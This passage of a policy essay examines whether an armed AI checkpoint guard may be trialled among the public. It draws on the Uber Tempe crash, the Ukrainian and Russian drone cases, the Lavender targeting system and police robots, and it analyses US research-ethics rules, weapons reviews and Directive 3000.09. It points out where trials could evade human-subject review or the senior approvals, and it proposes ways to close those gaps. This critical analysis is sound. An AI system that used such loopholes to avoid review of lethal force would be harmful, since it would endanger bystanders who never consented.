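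The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, about as long as the guard has to judge a speeding car. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

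Arizona's democratic government had welcomed such tests, so on Steel's argument Uber had the community's permission. That permission covered at most a careful trial, and Uber still had to consider pedestrians who cross in the wrong place and check that its employee stayed alert. The investigators criticised Uber's safety management and the state's weak oversight. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The employee later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

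Necessity is a much better argument for road tests, even with deaths like this one, than for trials of an armed guard. A car has to move through traffic to show how it handles it, and a moving car is dangerous. A guard can warn drivers, lower its barrier and decide whether to fire without any ammunition. An advocate of armed trials might argue that society accepts road tests despite the deaths, and so should accept a careful test of an armed guard. The comparison has some force, since both machines might kill a stranger by misreading what they see. But killing is what a gun is for, so the only question after a fatal shot is whether the guard chose the right person, whereas a car that hits anyone has failed at its task.

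The Tempe crash is also a reason not to rely on a human supervisor to make an armed trial safe. Uber's employee only had to watch and brake when needed, but many uneventful hours had probably made it hard to stay alert. A soldier beside the guard's off switch would have the same dull job, with less time to stop the guard before it fired.

### Role players and soldiers

An advocate of lethal trials could try to answer the whole objection by keeping the public away and asking volunteers to drive at a loaded guard system on a closed range. The system would be able to kill, and everyone in danger would have agreed to the risk.

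Consent can justify a great deal of risk in these trials, but probably not all of it. According to Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, research regulations around the world set no limit on the risks that consenting adults may take, yet most review committees still reject some risks as too high. The usual explanation is that very dangerous studies might damage public trust. Segal and Wendler object that this gives no reason to oppose the danger itself.

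The volunteers' risk would be high by medical standards. If 20 role players each made 25 ambiguous approaches, and the guard wrongly fired on one such approach in 10,000, each volunteer would have a 0.25 percent chance of being shot. That is roughly 80 times the risk in early drug trials with healthy volunteers, where about 0.003 percent suffer a life-threatening event or die, based on figures in the NIAID report. The 500 approaches would also be far too few to establish that the guard was safe. The argument from necessity applies to the role players as well, since they could make the same approaches to a disabled gun.

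Whether consent is free also depends on who the volunteers are. Soldiers are the cheapest role players, but a private whose sergeant asks for volunteers may reasonably worry about what will happen if they refuse. The Nuremberg Code requires consent free of duress, and the Pentagon's rules for research on service members keep superiors out of recruitment sessions for this reason. A mission could go further by having a civilian do the recruiting, keeping refusals secret from the unit, and giving soldiers who decline an equally good posting for the week. Townspeople hired as role players face a different pressure if the pay is several times what they could earn at the market. Higher pay is fair for work that is only tiring or unpleasant, but it is a problem when it persuades someone to take a risk of death they would otherwise refuse.

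If an officer orders a soldier to drive the car, the soldier has not consented to the risk. Armies may order soldiers into danger, and most soldiers accept this when they enlist, but they accept it for the sake of a mission. It is a stretch to say this covers serving as a target while engineers find out whether their software works. If the gun is disabled, the order is much like any other training duty.

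The soldiers who supervise a trial also need protection. Suppose the gun fires only when a soldier releases the shot. If the AI guard mistakes a family in a minibus for a threat and the soldier fires because he relied on it, he will have killed them. He may live with that for decades, although he never chose to join an experiment. Before the trial starts, the mission should tell these soldiers how often it expects the guard to be wrong and let them refuse the post without any mark on their record.

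## Is early use in war and policing an experiment on the public?

A mission forbidden to run an armed trial could instead arm all 200 guards and call their first three months ordinary service. If one in 10,000 ambiguous encounters led to a wrongful shooting, there would be about 36 wrongful shootings in those months, compared with an average of 0.18 in a three-month armed trial of a single guard. The trial would at least have engineers watching and a rule for stopping.

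The strongest reply to a ban on armed trials is probably that it may only move the danger into service, where more people are exposed to it and fewer are measuring it. This reply assumes that armies and police forces find out what new weapons will do by using them around people. They sometimes do, though less often and less carefully than the weapons' advertising suggests.

### What turns use into an experiment

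In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental while people have too little experience operating it to judge its risks and benefits. Google's smart glasses were experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. After 50 years of nuclear power, people know a lot about running reactors but very little about storing waste for 10,000 years. Similarly, the guard could have years of experience with market traffic and none with an election riot.

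In *Society as a laboratory* (1994), the sociologists Krohn and Weyer argue that an experiment requires hypotheses, a situation in which somebody can test them and observe the effects, and an organised research process, in addition to uncertainty. They argue that complex technologies often meet these conditions without anyone admitting it, and call such cases implicit experiments. One of their examples is Aegis, the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's data tapes showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew in its combat information centre had reported it descending. Investigators found that the system had worked properly and blamed human error. Krohn and Weyer respond that a badly designed link between crew and machine is also a human error, made by designers who lacked reliable data on how crew and machine behave together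 in combat.

They also mention an objection from another sociologist, Brian Wynne, that in such cases nobody states or even recognises the hypotheses supposedly under test. The objection matters in practice because, if no one writes down beforehand what a weapon should do, people can later explain away almost anything it does.

Early use is most clearly an experiment when the outcome is uncertain and somebody collects data in order to learn from it. If the outcome is uncertain but nobody tries to learn from it, early use is a gamble. This may be morally worse than an experiment, because it exposes people to the same danger without producing knowledge that could help others. But an experiment also uses people to gain knowledge, so it normally needs their consent.

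### Prototypes on the battlefield

Some Western armed forces now want to learn this way. *Deploying Prototype Warfare*, by the British defence company QinetiQ, defines "prototype warfare" as a willingness to fight with equipment that armies would not normally consider ready, and adds that the right safety measures should be in place.

Hoijtink (2022), in *'Prototype warfare'*, studied how the idea of prototype warfare spread through the American, British and Dutch forces. Hoijtink argues that it treats a failure as useful data and a reason for another experiment, whereas ordinary testing would count the failure against the product. Critics can therefore hardly ever show that a programme has failed. People elsewhere who are subjected to the technology suffer the consequences.

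Hoijtink's main case, which involved no weapons, is a data centre that the Dutch army set up in March 2020 to help with the Covid-19 pandemic. The centre began tracking protest movements and public opinion in the Netherlands without a legal basis. When a newspaper exposed this, the defence minister told parliament that the centre was experimental and admitted that the army had used the pandemic to practise because it had no combat to practise in at the time. She used the word "experimental" to ask for less protection for the people involved, although in medicine calling something an experiment gives them more.

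The same case weakens Hoijtink's claim that such programmes are largely immune to criticism, since the minister paused the centre's work after the newspaper and parliament objected. But the army was watching its own voters in a democracy. Residents of a foreign town with a new kind of checkpoint would have much less influence.

### Three robots in Iraq

An army doesn't always learn much from early use, even when it deliberately sends a new weapon to war. In 2007 the US Army sent three armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq. Each was a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun, and a soldier drove it and fired the gun by remote control. Because the robots never chose targets, the deployment could not test a machine's judgement. It might have shown whether soldiers judge worse through a camera than on the spot, but commanders kept the robots in fixed positions behind sandbags, and the robots never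 fired in combat.

In 2008 an army official said that the gun on a SWORDS robot had moved without a command. The manufacturer replied that the unintended movements had happened in testing, before the army certified the robots as safe to deploy. If so, ordinary tests found the fault, and the deployment showed little except that commanders did not trust the machine. Soldiers who distrust a weapon will sensibly keep it where it can do no harm, which protects bystanders but makes the deployment a poor test of the weapon.

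### Ukraine's invitation to test weapons

In July 2025 Brave1, a defence technology body backed by the Ukrainian government, launched Test in Ukraine, a programme that invites foreign companies and governments to submit prototypes, including AI products. Euronews' *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine* (2025) reported that Brave1 would try these out on the battlefield. Brave1's own statement, quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian defence-tech cluster Brave1 presents platform for testing foreign technologies* (2025), offered testing grounds with "conditions close to combat", which are much less dangerous than a battlefield. The first trial fit Brave1's description, as the German arms company Diehl tested a ground robot on a Ukrainian brigade's training ground, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*.

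*Ukraine's Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms* (Kohanets, 2025) reported that 45 foreign companies had applied by 11 August, and that the head of Brave1 told them they would not have to wait months for testing permits. Companies that apply may not go on to run trials at the front, however. In an interview with Buchatskiy and Honcharuk (2026), of a defence research institute in Kyiv, the interviewer remarked that American and allied companies often talk about testing in Ukraine but few have done it consistently.

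Some front-line testing happens through personal contacts. Sifted's *‘The biggest lab we see in the world for defence’* (2025) describes Jeffrey Katz, an entrepreneur whose company makes an AI "brain" for autonomous drones. Katz can box up a new version, send it to a military brigade and have it tested live. This has all the features of an experiment, and the risk is shared by the soldiers who launch the drone, the people it is aimed at and anyone living under its path, in most cases not by choice.

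The testers' records matter as much as the test location. Companies in the official programme receive performance analytics and comments from users, according to Digital State UA. A brigade can say whether a drone was easy to launch and whether it hit something. But if the drone lost its radio link, the brigade may not know whether it passed over a military lorry and struck a bus, because a one-way drone normally destroys its memory on impact. Jamming, the main reason for giving drones more autonomy, also cuts off the video that would show how they behave without an operator.

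Rewards can distort the record further. *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War* (Schwarz, 2026) describes a Brave1 scheme that gives Ukrainian units points towards new weapons: 40 for destroying a tank and 12 for killing a Russian soldier. Under those rules, a unit would earn nothing when its drone correctly turned away from a civilian car. The scheme may be a good way to send weapons to effective units, but a test of an AI system's judgement would also have to score restraint.

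### Kyiv and the drones that find their own targets

Russia's drone attacks on Ukraine are the clearest recent candidate for an experiment on the public. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Russia had also been sending jet-powered drones in daylight, when they work less well, and analysts believe it did so to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. If this inference about Russia's motives is right, people in Ukrainian cities were part of the calibration.

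Early use in war does involve uncertainty about how well these systems work. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, said that AI-equipped drones were hitting Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia although automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). But calling these attacks an experiment adds little to the case against them, because firing drones into a city with such poor recognition would be wrong even if Russia learned nothing from it.

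Reports about such weapons often conflate three claims: that a drone flew without satellite navigation, that it homed in on a target a person had chosen, and that it chose the target itself. Kryzhanivska notes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but that does not establish that the drones over Kyiv on 2 December did so. Reports about ground robots can cause similar confusion, because people may still be steering every machine in an attack without soldiers on the ground. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, describes an assault in which Russian drones defeated the robots.

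The best-known example of a claim that came to be treated as fact is from Libya. A 2021 UN report raised the possibility that Turkish-made Kargu drones had autonomously attacked fighters there a year earlier. The American digital rights group EFF later wrote about the attack as if it had definitely happened, while Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What’s Next?* called it a rumour in 2024. By then a Ukrainian commander, Yaroslav Honchar, was saying that Ukraine already carried out fully robotic operations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought this was widely accepted, but militaries released no performance data that could have confirmed it.

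The evidence from 2026 is better. The most specific case is the July strike on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, where operators chose the area and software apparently chose the target within it. Even in that case, Ukrainian commanders had to work out afterwards what the software had done. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to keep guiding drones to an area before the drones search alone. He warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong on the way and endanger civilians.

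Autonomous killing has very probably happened, in the limited sense that software made the final choice within an area people had picked. That is still far from the guard's choice of whether to give a warning, use a barrier or shoot.

### Lists of names in Gaza

The disputed software in Gaza was used to recommend targets and did not control weapons. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how closely they resembled known militants and at one point marked about 37,000 of them as suspected militants. The officers said that the army checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 percent of them correct, and then approved the list for wide use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that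 the target was a man.

The Israeli military disputes this. It said, as Scientific American noted, that it does not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives", and it described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare sources.

If the officers' account is accurate, the army did run a test, and the result should have alarmed it. An error rate of 10 percent in a list of 37,000 means about 3,700 people wrongly marked as militants. The sample measured only whether the names were right, not whether officers would catch the wrong ones or how many relatives and neighbours would die with each target. The army could have learned those things from the strikes only if someone had gone back to count, and Israel has published no such figures.

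A person approved each strike, so Lavender did not have real lethal capability. But at 20 seconds a name, that approval may have provided little control. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 made the same point about American systems, saying that human approval may not secure real control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). How much checking people actually do is therefore as important as who approves the strike when deciding what counts as an armed trial.

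### Police robots

Police forces have used robotic weapons much less than armies have, and people have controlled the weapon in every prominent case. In Dallas in July 2016, a gunman killed five police officers and then held out for hours. Officers attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to him and detonated them. This was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot.

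The Dallas police were improvising to stop a gunman. The outcome was uncertain, but they had no research question and could learn little from one explosion about the next. By the three marks, this was closer to a gamble than an experiment. It still had a lasting effect, because it gave other departments a precedent to cite.

A California law requires local governments to approve their police forces' use of military-style equipment, so San Francisco's Board of Supervisors had to vote on a policy for robots. On 29 November 2022 it voted eight to three to let police use robots to deliver deadly force as a last resort. After protests, the board reversed itself a week later and barred the practice for the time being. This process gave residents a say before police armed a robot, which people targeted with a new weapon in war almost never get.

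The AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, spent about a year considering a small trial in which police would use a drone carrying a Taser, and voted eight to four against it in May 2022. Weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop Taser drones for schools. The board had advised on a limited police trial with safeguards and had not reviewed this much larger idea. Nine of its members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

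In 2025 Florida funded a pilot scheme to defend schools with drones from a Texas company, Campus Guardian Angel. A remote operator can fly the drones at an attacker and fire pepper spray from them. Shootings are rare enough at any one school that the scheme will mostly measure performance in drills, and role players can supply that evidence without any pupils in the building.

EFF wants a complete ban on armed police robots, including remote-controlled ones and those with weapons such as tear gas. It argues that police tend to extend emergency tools to protests and petty crime, and that it is much harder to take a technology away from them than to stop them buying it. Van de Poel discusses this difficulty as the control dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know its effects, and by the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. The first use of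 a police robot therefore matters beyond the casualties it causes. The dilemma also counts against learning by deployment, since a city may have bought the robots and trained the officers before it learns that it has made a mistake.

### Learning fast and paying for it

Defenders of early use have a strong case in Ukraine. Daily Maverick's *Crossed wires* (2026) reports the view of the head of a Ukrainian start-up accelerator that companies have about six months to put a product into service before Russia finds a countermeasure. The guard's four-year trial would span about eight such cycles. A country that waited for that much evidence would fight with weapons its enemy had already learned to defeat, and its own soldiers and civilians would die as a result.

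Peacetime armies make a milder version of the argument. Kaushal and Louth, in *Prototype Warfare in the Maritime Domain*, find that military buying processes put assurance and low risk ahead of speed and learning, and that officials' personal liability discourages experiments. Their complaint is reasonable for a mine-hunting boat, but it is good that somebody fears being held liable when the experiment involves a gun beside a market.

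Critics mainly object that the people who gain from fast learning are often not the people who bear its risks. Schwarz notes that testing in battle raises the value of young weapons companies, while the risk falls very unevenly. The International Trade Administration's *Ukraine Country Commercial Guide*, an American government publication for exporters, openly advertises a "unique opportunity to battle-test weapons". Daily Maverick quotes a Ukrainian member of parliament as saying that a drone is "still just a toy" if nobody has tested it in Ukraine.

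A combat record is somewhat useful to a buyer because it shows that a weapon survives mud and jamming. It is weak evidence of judgement for the same reasons as missile launches on a range, and also because the seller usually chooses which strikes to show.

The lawyer Sanders (2023), in *Why Ukraine should not become a testing ground*, divides the responsibility fairly. Sanders thinks it unrealistic to expect a country fighting for its survival to test the weapons it is given, and places the duty on the states that supply them. Before delivering a weapon, those states should check that it can be used lawfully and train soldiers to use it that way. A supplier in Munich or California is not under bombardment, so Ukraine's emergency does not excuse it from doing its own tests.

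The emergency is a much stronger justification for using a promising drone against soldiers on a stretch of front that civilians have left than for letting the same drone search for targets in a town. Ukrainians have drawn a similar distinction. In March 2025 Ukraine had no law on military AI, but people stayed in control of weapons, partly for safety, because object recognition had sometimes gone wrong, according to GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*.

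### Does the reply support armed trials?

The reply makes an armed trial of one supervised guard look almost humane by comparing it with the worst alternative, in which 200 untested guards go into service at once. But 200 guards with disabled guns, working beside soldiers for the same three months, would give about as many wrongful orders to fire without shooting anyone. The argument from early use is therefore a reason to test more before loading the gun. It favours an armed trial only if a mission is bound to deploy the guard and refuses every other kind of test, and such a mission seems unlikely to accept the result of an armed trial either.

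Even the best trial with disabled guns will leave some uncertainty, so the first armed months will be experimental in van de Poel's sense, whatever their official label. Van de Poel thinks individual consent is usually unworkable for new technologies, partly because the information people would need may not exist yet. He instead proposes 16 conditions, which he describes as a first attempt. Several apply directly to the market road.

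| Van de Poel's condition | What it could mean for the guard's first armed months |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks | The mission has finished the trials with a disabled gun |
| Monitoring of data and risks | Every encounter goes on record, including near misses, and somebody outside the mission collects complaints from the town |
| Ability and willingness to stop | Soldiers stay at the post, and one wrongful shot ends the armed use |
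| Deliberate, gradual scaling up | One checkpoint first, then perhaps five |
| No lock-in | The mission keeps its trained soldiers and has no contract for 200 guards |
| People can influence the experiment and withdraw from it | Residents help set its hours, and a second lane with soldiers takes equally long |
| Reversal of harm or, failing that, compensation | Money for victims is set aside before the first day |

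These conditions would have stopped most of the cases above. Residents of Kyiv could not withdraw from a drone attack, and people in Gaza could not ask how a name got on a list. San Francisco came closest to meeting the conditions, and as a result its robots stayed unarmed.

The framework is too lenient for a gun in one respect. Van de Poel asks only that people can reasonably expect some benefit. He omits the usual requirement that the benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody can calculate either for a truly new technology. But trials with a disabled gun can measure the guard's main danger, so the mission should have to measure it and show that the guard is safer than the alternatives.

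A real emergency might still justify using the guard before the tests are complete, for instance if bombers were attacking checkpoints every week and the mission had run out of soldiers. The guard would then be used to protect people, with learning as a by-product, and permission to use it should end when the emergency ends. The mission would also have to keep the same records as in a trial, so that the next commander facing the choice would have evidence that this one lacked.

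## Who must approve such a trial, and what escapes their review?

No single body decides whether an armed trial among the public may go ahead. Ethics committees review research on people, government lawyers review new weapons, and senior defence officials approve autonomous ones. All of them could do their jobs properly without anyone setting a limit on the danger to drivers. Which reviews apply depends largely on whether the people running the mission call the trial research, a test or ordinary use.

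A UN mission gets its troops and most of their equipment from member states, so the guard would mainly come under the rules of the country that sent it. The United States publishes unusually detailed rules, so the example here is an American contingent that wants to run the trial on the market road.

### Is a driver a human subject?

The Pentagon's rules on research ethics are in 32 CFR 219, its version of a regulation that most American agencies share. The regulation defines a human subject as a "living individual" with whom an investigator intervenes or interacts, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains or uses.

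Changing a person's surroundings for research counts as an intervention, so lowering a barrier in front of a car probably would too. Behaviour is private only where people can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording them, so most of what happens on a public road is not private.

The driver whose minibus overshoots the sign is a research subject if testers study how she responds to the guard's warning. Her passenger, asleep in the back, probably isn't. The stallholder whom a stray round could kill isn't a subject either, because nobody collects information about him. A trial run in shadow mode may have no research subjects at all.

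The regulation covers people whose data the trial collects, but not others whom the trial may endanger. A committee may still ask about the stallholder, but the regulation only requires it to weigh the risks to subjects. Under the regulation, committees also should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. A committee that approved a trial with a disabled gun would not have to consider whether the trial might lead to the use of 200 armed guards.

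### Consent and Pentagon money

The regulation's exception for minimal-risk research would not excuse an armed trial from getting consent, at least from a driver with bad brakes. A separate statute, 10 U.S.C. 980, is stricter. It bars the Pentagon from spending money on research "involving a human being as an experimental subject" without informed consent in advance. The Secretary of Defense can waive this only for a project to develop a medical product that the armed forces need, and only if the project may directly benefit the subject. The waiver therefore could not cover a trial of an armed guard. If the drivers are experimental subjects, the trial is illegal without their consent.

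The Pentagon's Instruction 3216.02, which puts these rules into practice, defines the statute's term "experimental subject" narrowly, as someone with whom researchers intervene or interact mainly to find out what effect this has. The armed trial's testers could argue that they are studying the guard's decisions, not the drivers.

That reply works less well for the safer trial on the same road, because the testers there are measuring the effect on drivers. The gun is disabled, and they compare how reliably drivers obey the guard and a soldier. The statute could therefore obstruct the safe trial more than the dangerous one. The mission could avoid this problem by asking for consent in a separate lane, as long as passengers agreed too.

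### When a test is not research

These protections apply only to research, which the regulation defines as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". The definition includes testing and evaluation, so calling the trial a test doesn't automatically exempt it. But the mission could say it only wants to know whether this guard works at this checkpoint. The regulation also excludes authorised operational activities in support of defence missions, and each agency decides which activities qualify.

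The 2011 edition of Instruction 3216.02 said more directly that activities performed solely for an operational test were not research on human subjects. The Pentagon replaced that edition in 2020, but an official could probably still reach the same conclusion under the regulation.

Most equipment tests, such as checking whether a new radio works in the rain, can sensibly go ahead without an ethics committee. Requiring consent forms from the crew of every new lorry would make nobody much safer. The people in danger in such tests are usually soldiers, whom the army already has other duties to protect, whereas most of those in danger on the market road have no such relationship with the army.

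If the trial were split and university researchers came along to interview drivers about their trust in robots, the interviews would be research. A committee might then review the questionnaire but have no authority over the gun.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee must approve research with human participants that the ministry carries out, funds or sponsors. This requirement comes from ministry policy, not a statute. Role players on a range would normally come before the committee if researchers were studying them. A driver who never enrolled would count as a participant only if someone decided to interpret the term broadly.

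The European Union's AI Act (2024) deals more directly with trials among the public, because it regulates tests of high-risk AI outside the laboratory. Developers need approval for a test plan and, normally, the informed consent of participants, who can withdraw at any time. A test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. A police test may go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but only if neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the participants, which a trial with a loaded gun could not guarantee.

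However, the Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the mission's guard would fall outside it. If a police force bought the same machine to guard a football ground, the exclusion would no longer apply. Even then, the Act's rules on real-world tests cover only listed high-risk uses, and armed guarding isn't clearly one of them.

### The weapons review

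Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires a state to check whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when the state starts to study or develop the weapon, so lawyers should examine the guard long before it reaches the market road.

Many states, including Nepal, India and Pakistan, have not joined the protocol. The United States hasn't joined either, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the armed forces buy or modify autonomous weapons. States rarely publish their reviews, and the protocol doesn't provide for anyone outside the government to check them.

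A weapons review also concerns the weapon's normal use, which a trial may not resemble. Lawyers might approve the guard because soldiers could lawfully use it on an empty lane during a curfew, but that would not settle whether the mission may test it on a market day. The lawyers also need to know how often the guard mistakes a civilian for an attacker, which they can learn only from tests. If the mission runs those tests in public with the guard armed, it exposes civilians to a weapon before anyone has established that it is lawful. It can avoid this by giving the lawyers results from trials with a disabled gun.

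Software that changes after the review is harder to deal with. A guard with monthly updates might need 12 reviews a year, and one that learned from every shift could differ from the reviewed version by the first evening. Lawyers could approve only a frozen version, or they could approve a set of limits, such as a rule that the guard must warn a driver whenever there is time, and require engineers to show that each update stays within them. Approving limits would let the mission fix faults faster, but it relies on tests catching changes that nobody intended. A frozen version seems better for a gun beside a market.

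Reviewers may also have very little time. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up the use of weapons against drones. It says legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

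This haste is defensible when drones are attacking a base, since people can also die waiting for a slow review. The order does not apply to checkpoint guards. If the Pentagon extended the same approach to them, an official would find it easier to approve a guard he had doubts about than to refuse it.

### The standard for policing

Outside combat, human rights law limits the use of lethal force even against a dangerous driver. Under the UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990), officers may intentionally use lethal force only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. They must normally identify themselves and give a clear warning, with enough time for people to obey. The principles also apply to soldiers who exercise police powers, so they apply to much of the work at a checkpoint. They are not a treaty, but courts and UN bodies often rely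 on them.

Under one of the principles, governments should carefully evaluate the development and deployment of non-lethal incapacitating weapons to "minimize the risk of endangering uninvolved persons", a phrase that describes the drivers and stallholders almost exactly. The principle covers only these weapons, so it would apply to the guard's smoke launcher but not to its gun. The drafters may have assumed that everyone already knew what a police firearm did and that a trained officer would decide when to use it. If tear gas needs careful evaluation to protect people nearby, a gun controlled by new software surely needs at least as much.

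The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, came closer to requiring this in its General Comment 36 (2018). It said that states should not develop autonomous weapons and put them into operation unless they have established that their use respects the right to life. An armed trial meant to find out whether the guard respects that right would arguably put the guard into operation before this had been established.

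Courts can also hold the planners of a trial to account. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a case in which British soldiers had killed three IRA members in Gibraltar, wrongly believing that they were about to set off a bomb. By ten votes to nine, the court held that Britain had violated the right to life of those killed. It faulted the way the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. It did not blame the soldiers who fired, because they honestly believed what their superiors had told them. By the same reasoning, a victim's family could challenge the decision to load the guard's gun, even if the guard worked as designed and its crew made no mistake.

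A family in the market town might never get that far. In *Behrami* (2007), the same court refused to hear a complaint from Kosovo about unexploded cluster bomblets that had killed one boy and blinded another. It held that the failure to clear them was attributable to the UN, which is not a party to the European convention. If a UN mission ran the trial, a European country that supplied the guard could raise the same defence. The court has no jurisdiction over American troops.

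### Two approvals and a gap between them

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

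Before development, the officials must verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that testing is planned and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. They must also check that the design accounts for "risks to non-targets", the directive's most direct reference to bystanders. The list for the second approval doesn't repeat that phrase. It requires a full legal review, a plan for monitoring the weapon and evidence that the tests were realistic enough given the possible consequences of an unintended attack.

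An armed trial could take place before the second approval, and perhaps before the first. The second is required before fielding, which the Department of Defense defines as making a weapon available for operational use, "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". If the mission called its three months on the market road an experiment, it could argue that it did not yet need that approval. The first is required before formal development, which starts only after engineers have completed a preliminary design, and somebody could load an early prototype before then.

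The argument has weaknesses. A guard that replaces a soldier at a working checkpoint is in operational use on any ordinary reading, even if the mission also serves as a test. The definition of fielding explicitly includes prototyping efforts, so calling the guard a prototype would not keep it from counting as fielded. Regional commanders also need approval before they employ an autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories. But the directive has no rule for an event that is both a test and an operation. One added sentence could settle this by defining fielding to include any use of a loaded autonomous weapon near people who have not consented.

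Everyone in the working group that supports the officials is a government employee or a serving member of the armed forces. Nobody in it represents people who live near a trial. This is normal for decisions about secret weapons, but it means that people who don't bear the risk judge how much of it is acceptable.

### Could the guard be exempt?

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from the senior review. A guard that proposes a shot for a soldier to release would probably qualify, but only if it had no mode meant to let it choose and attack targets by itself. The exemption would not apply if the mission plan included unlocking such a mode later.

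Another exemption covers weapons that defend occupied installations against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they aim at materiel. It was presumably written for incoming rockets. A commander could still argue that it covers the checkpoint guard, because the checkpoint is an installation, a car bomb is a sudden attack, and the guard shoots at vehicles. On that reading, the minibus would count as materiel even with the woman inside it.

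That reading should fail because the Pentagon's dictionary defines materiel as items needed to equip and support military activities, and a family's minibus is not such an item. A guard that fires at a windscreen is also, in effect, attacking a person. But the armed service that owns the guard would normally be the first to judge whether it needs the review, and may not ask the working group for advice.

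In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior officials can also ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing requirements, so the military would still have to test the guard for an urgent mission, but it could do so without the senior officials judging the results.

Outsiders can barely tell how the procedure works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019, more than six years after the original directive, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. In August 2023 an official said that the process under the new version had started, but would not discuss the details because they were classified. A long period without reviews could mean that the Pentagon was building few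 such weapons or that most of them fitted an exemption, and the public cannot check which.

### The rewrite that Trump ordered

The procedure may already have changed. President Trump set a 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That deadline fell on 3 September. In early December it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had issued the update, so anyone planning a trial would have to ask which version was in force.

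The memorandum orders faster adoption of AI and requires systems to be reliable and controllable. It gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, which they will publish only "where appropriate". It also calls for a plan that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. A range could be very useful to the guard, because most contingents could not afford to build a mock market road and hire inventive attackers. The memorandum does not specify whether the range would include physical roads or only computers.

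Other parts would make it harder to protect people on the road. No company may have the power to disable or substantially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The government understandably fears that a supplier could switch off a weapon in battle. But if the guard's manufacturer found a dangerous fault during the trial, it would have to persuade officials before it could stop the guard.

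The memorandum makes commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties, mainly those of Americans, and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a driver on a foreign road could not rely on it for protection.

People disagree about what the new directive should change. NOTUS reports in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that congressional Democrats fear the administration wants to weaken safety rules and human control. NOTUS adds that the 2023 directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. That is fair, although it does require rigorous testing of weapons that use AI.

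CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets, as well as the drone or gun that attacks them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more limited update. The wider definition has a practical advantage here because reviewers who examined only the guard's gun might find nothing new. The army might have bought the gun years ago, while the software that sends it orders runs on a computer in the next town.

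The doctrine on choosing targets has also moved towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous ones. It adds material on reducing harm to civilians. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems that need clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

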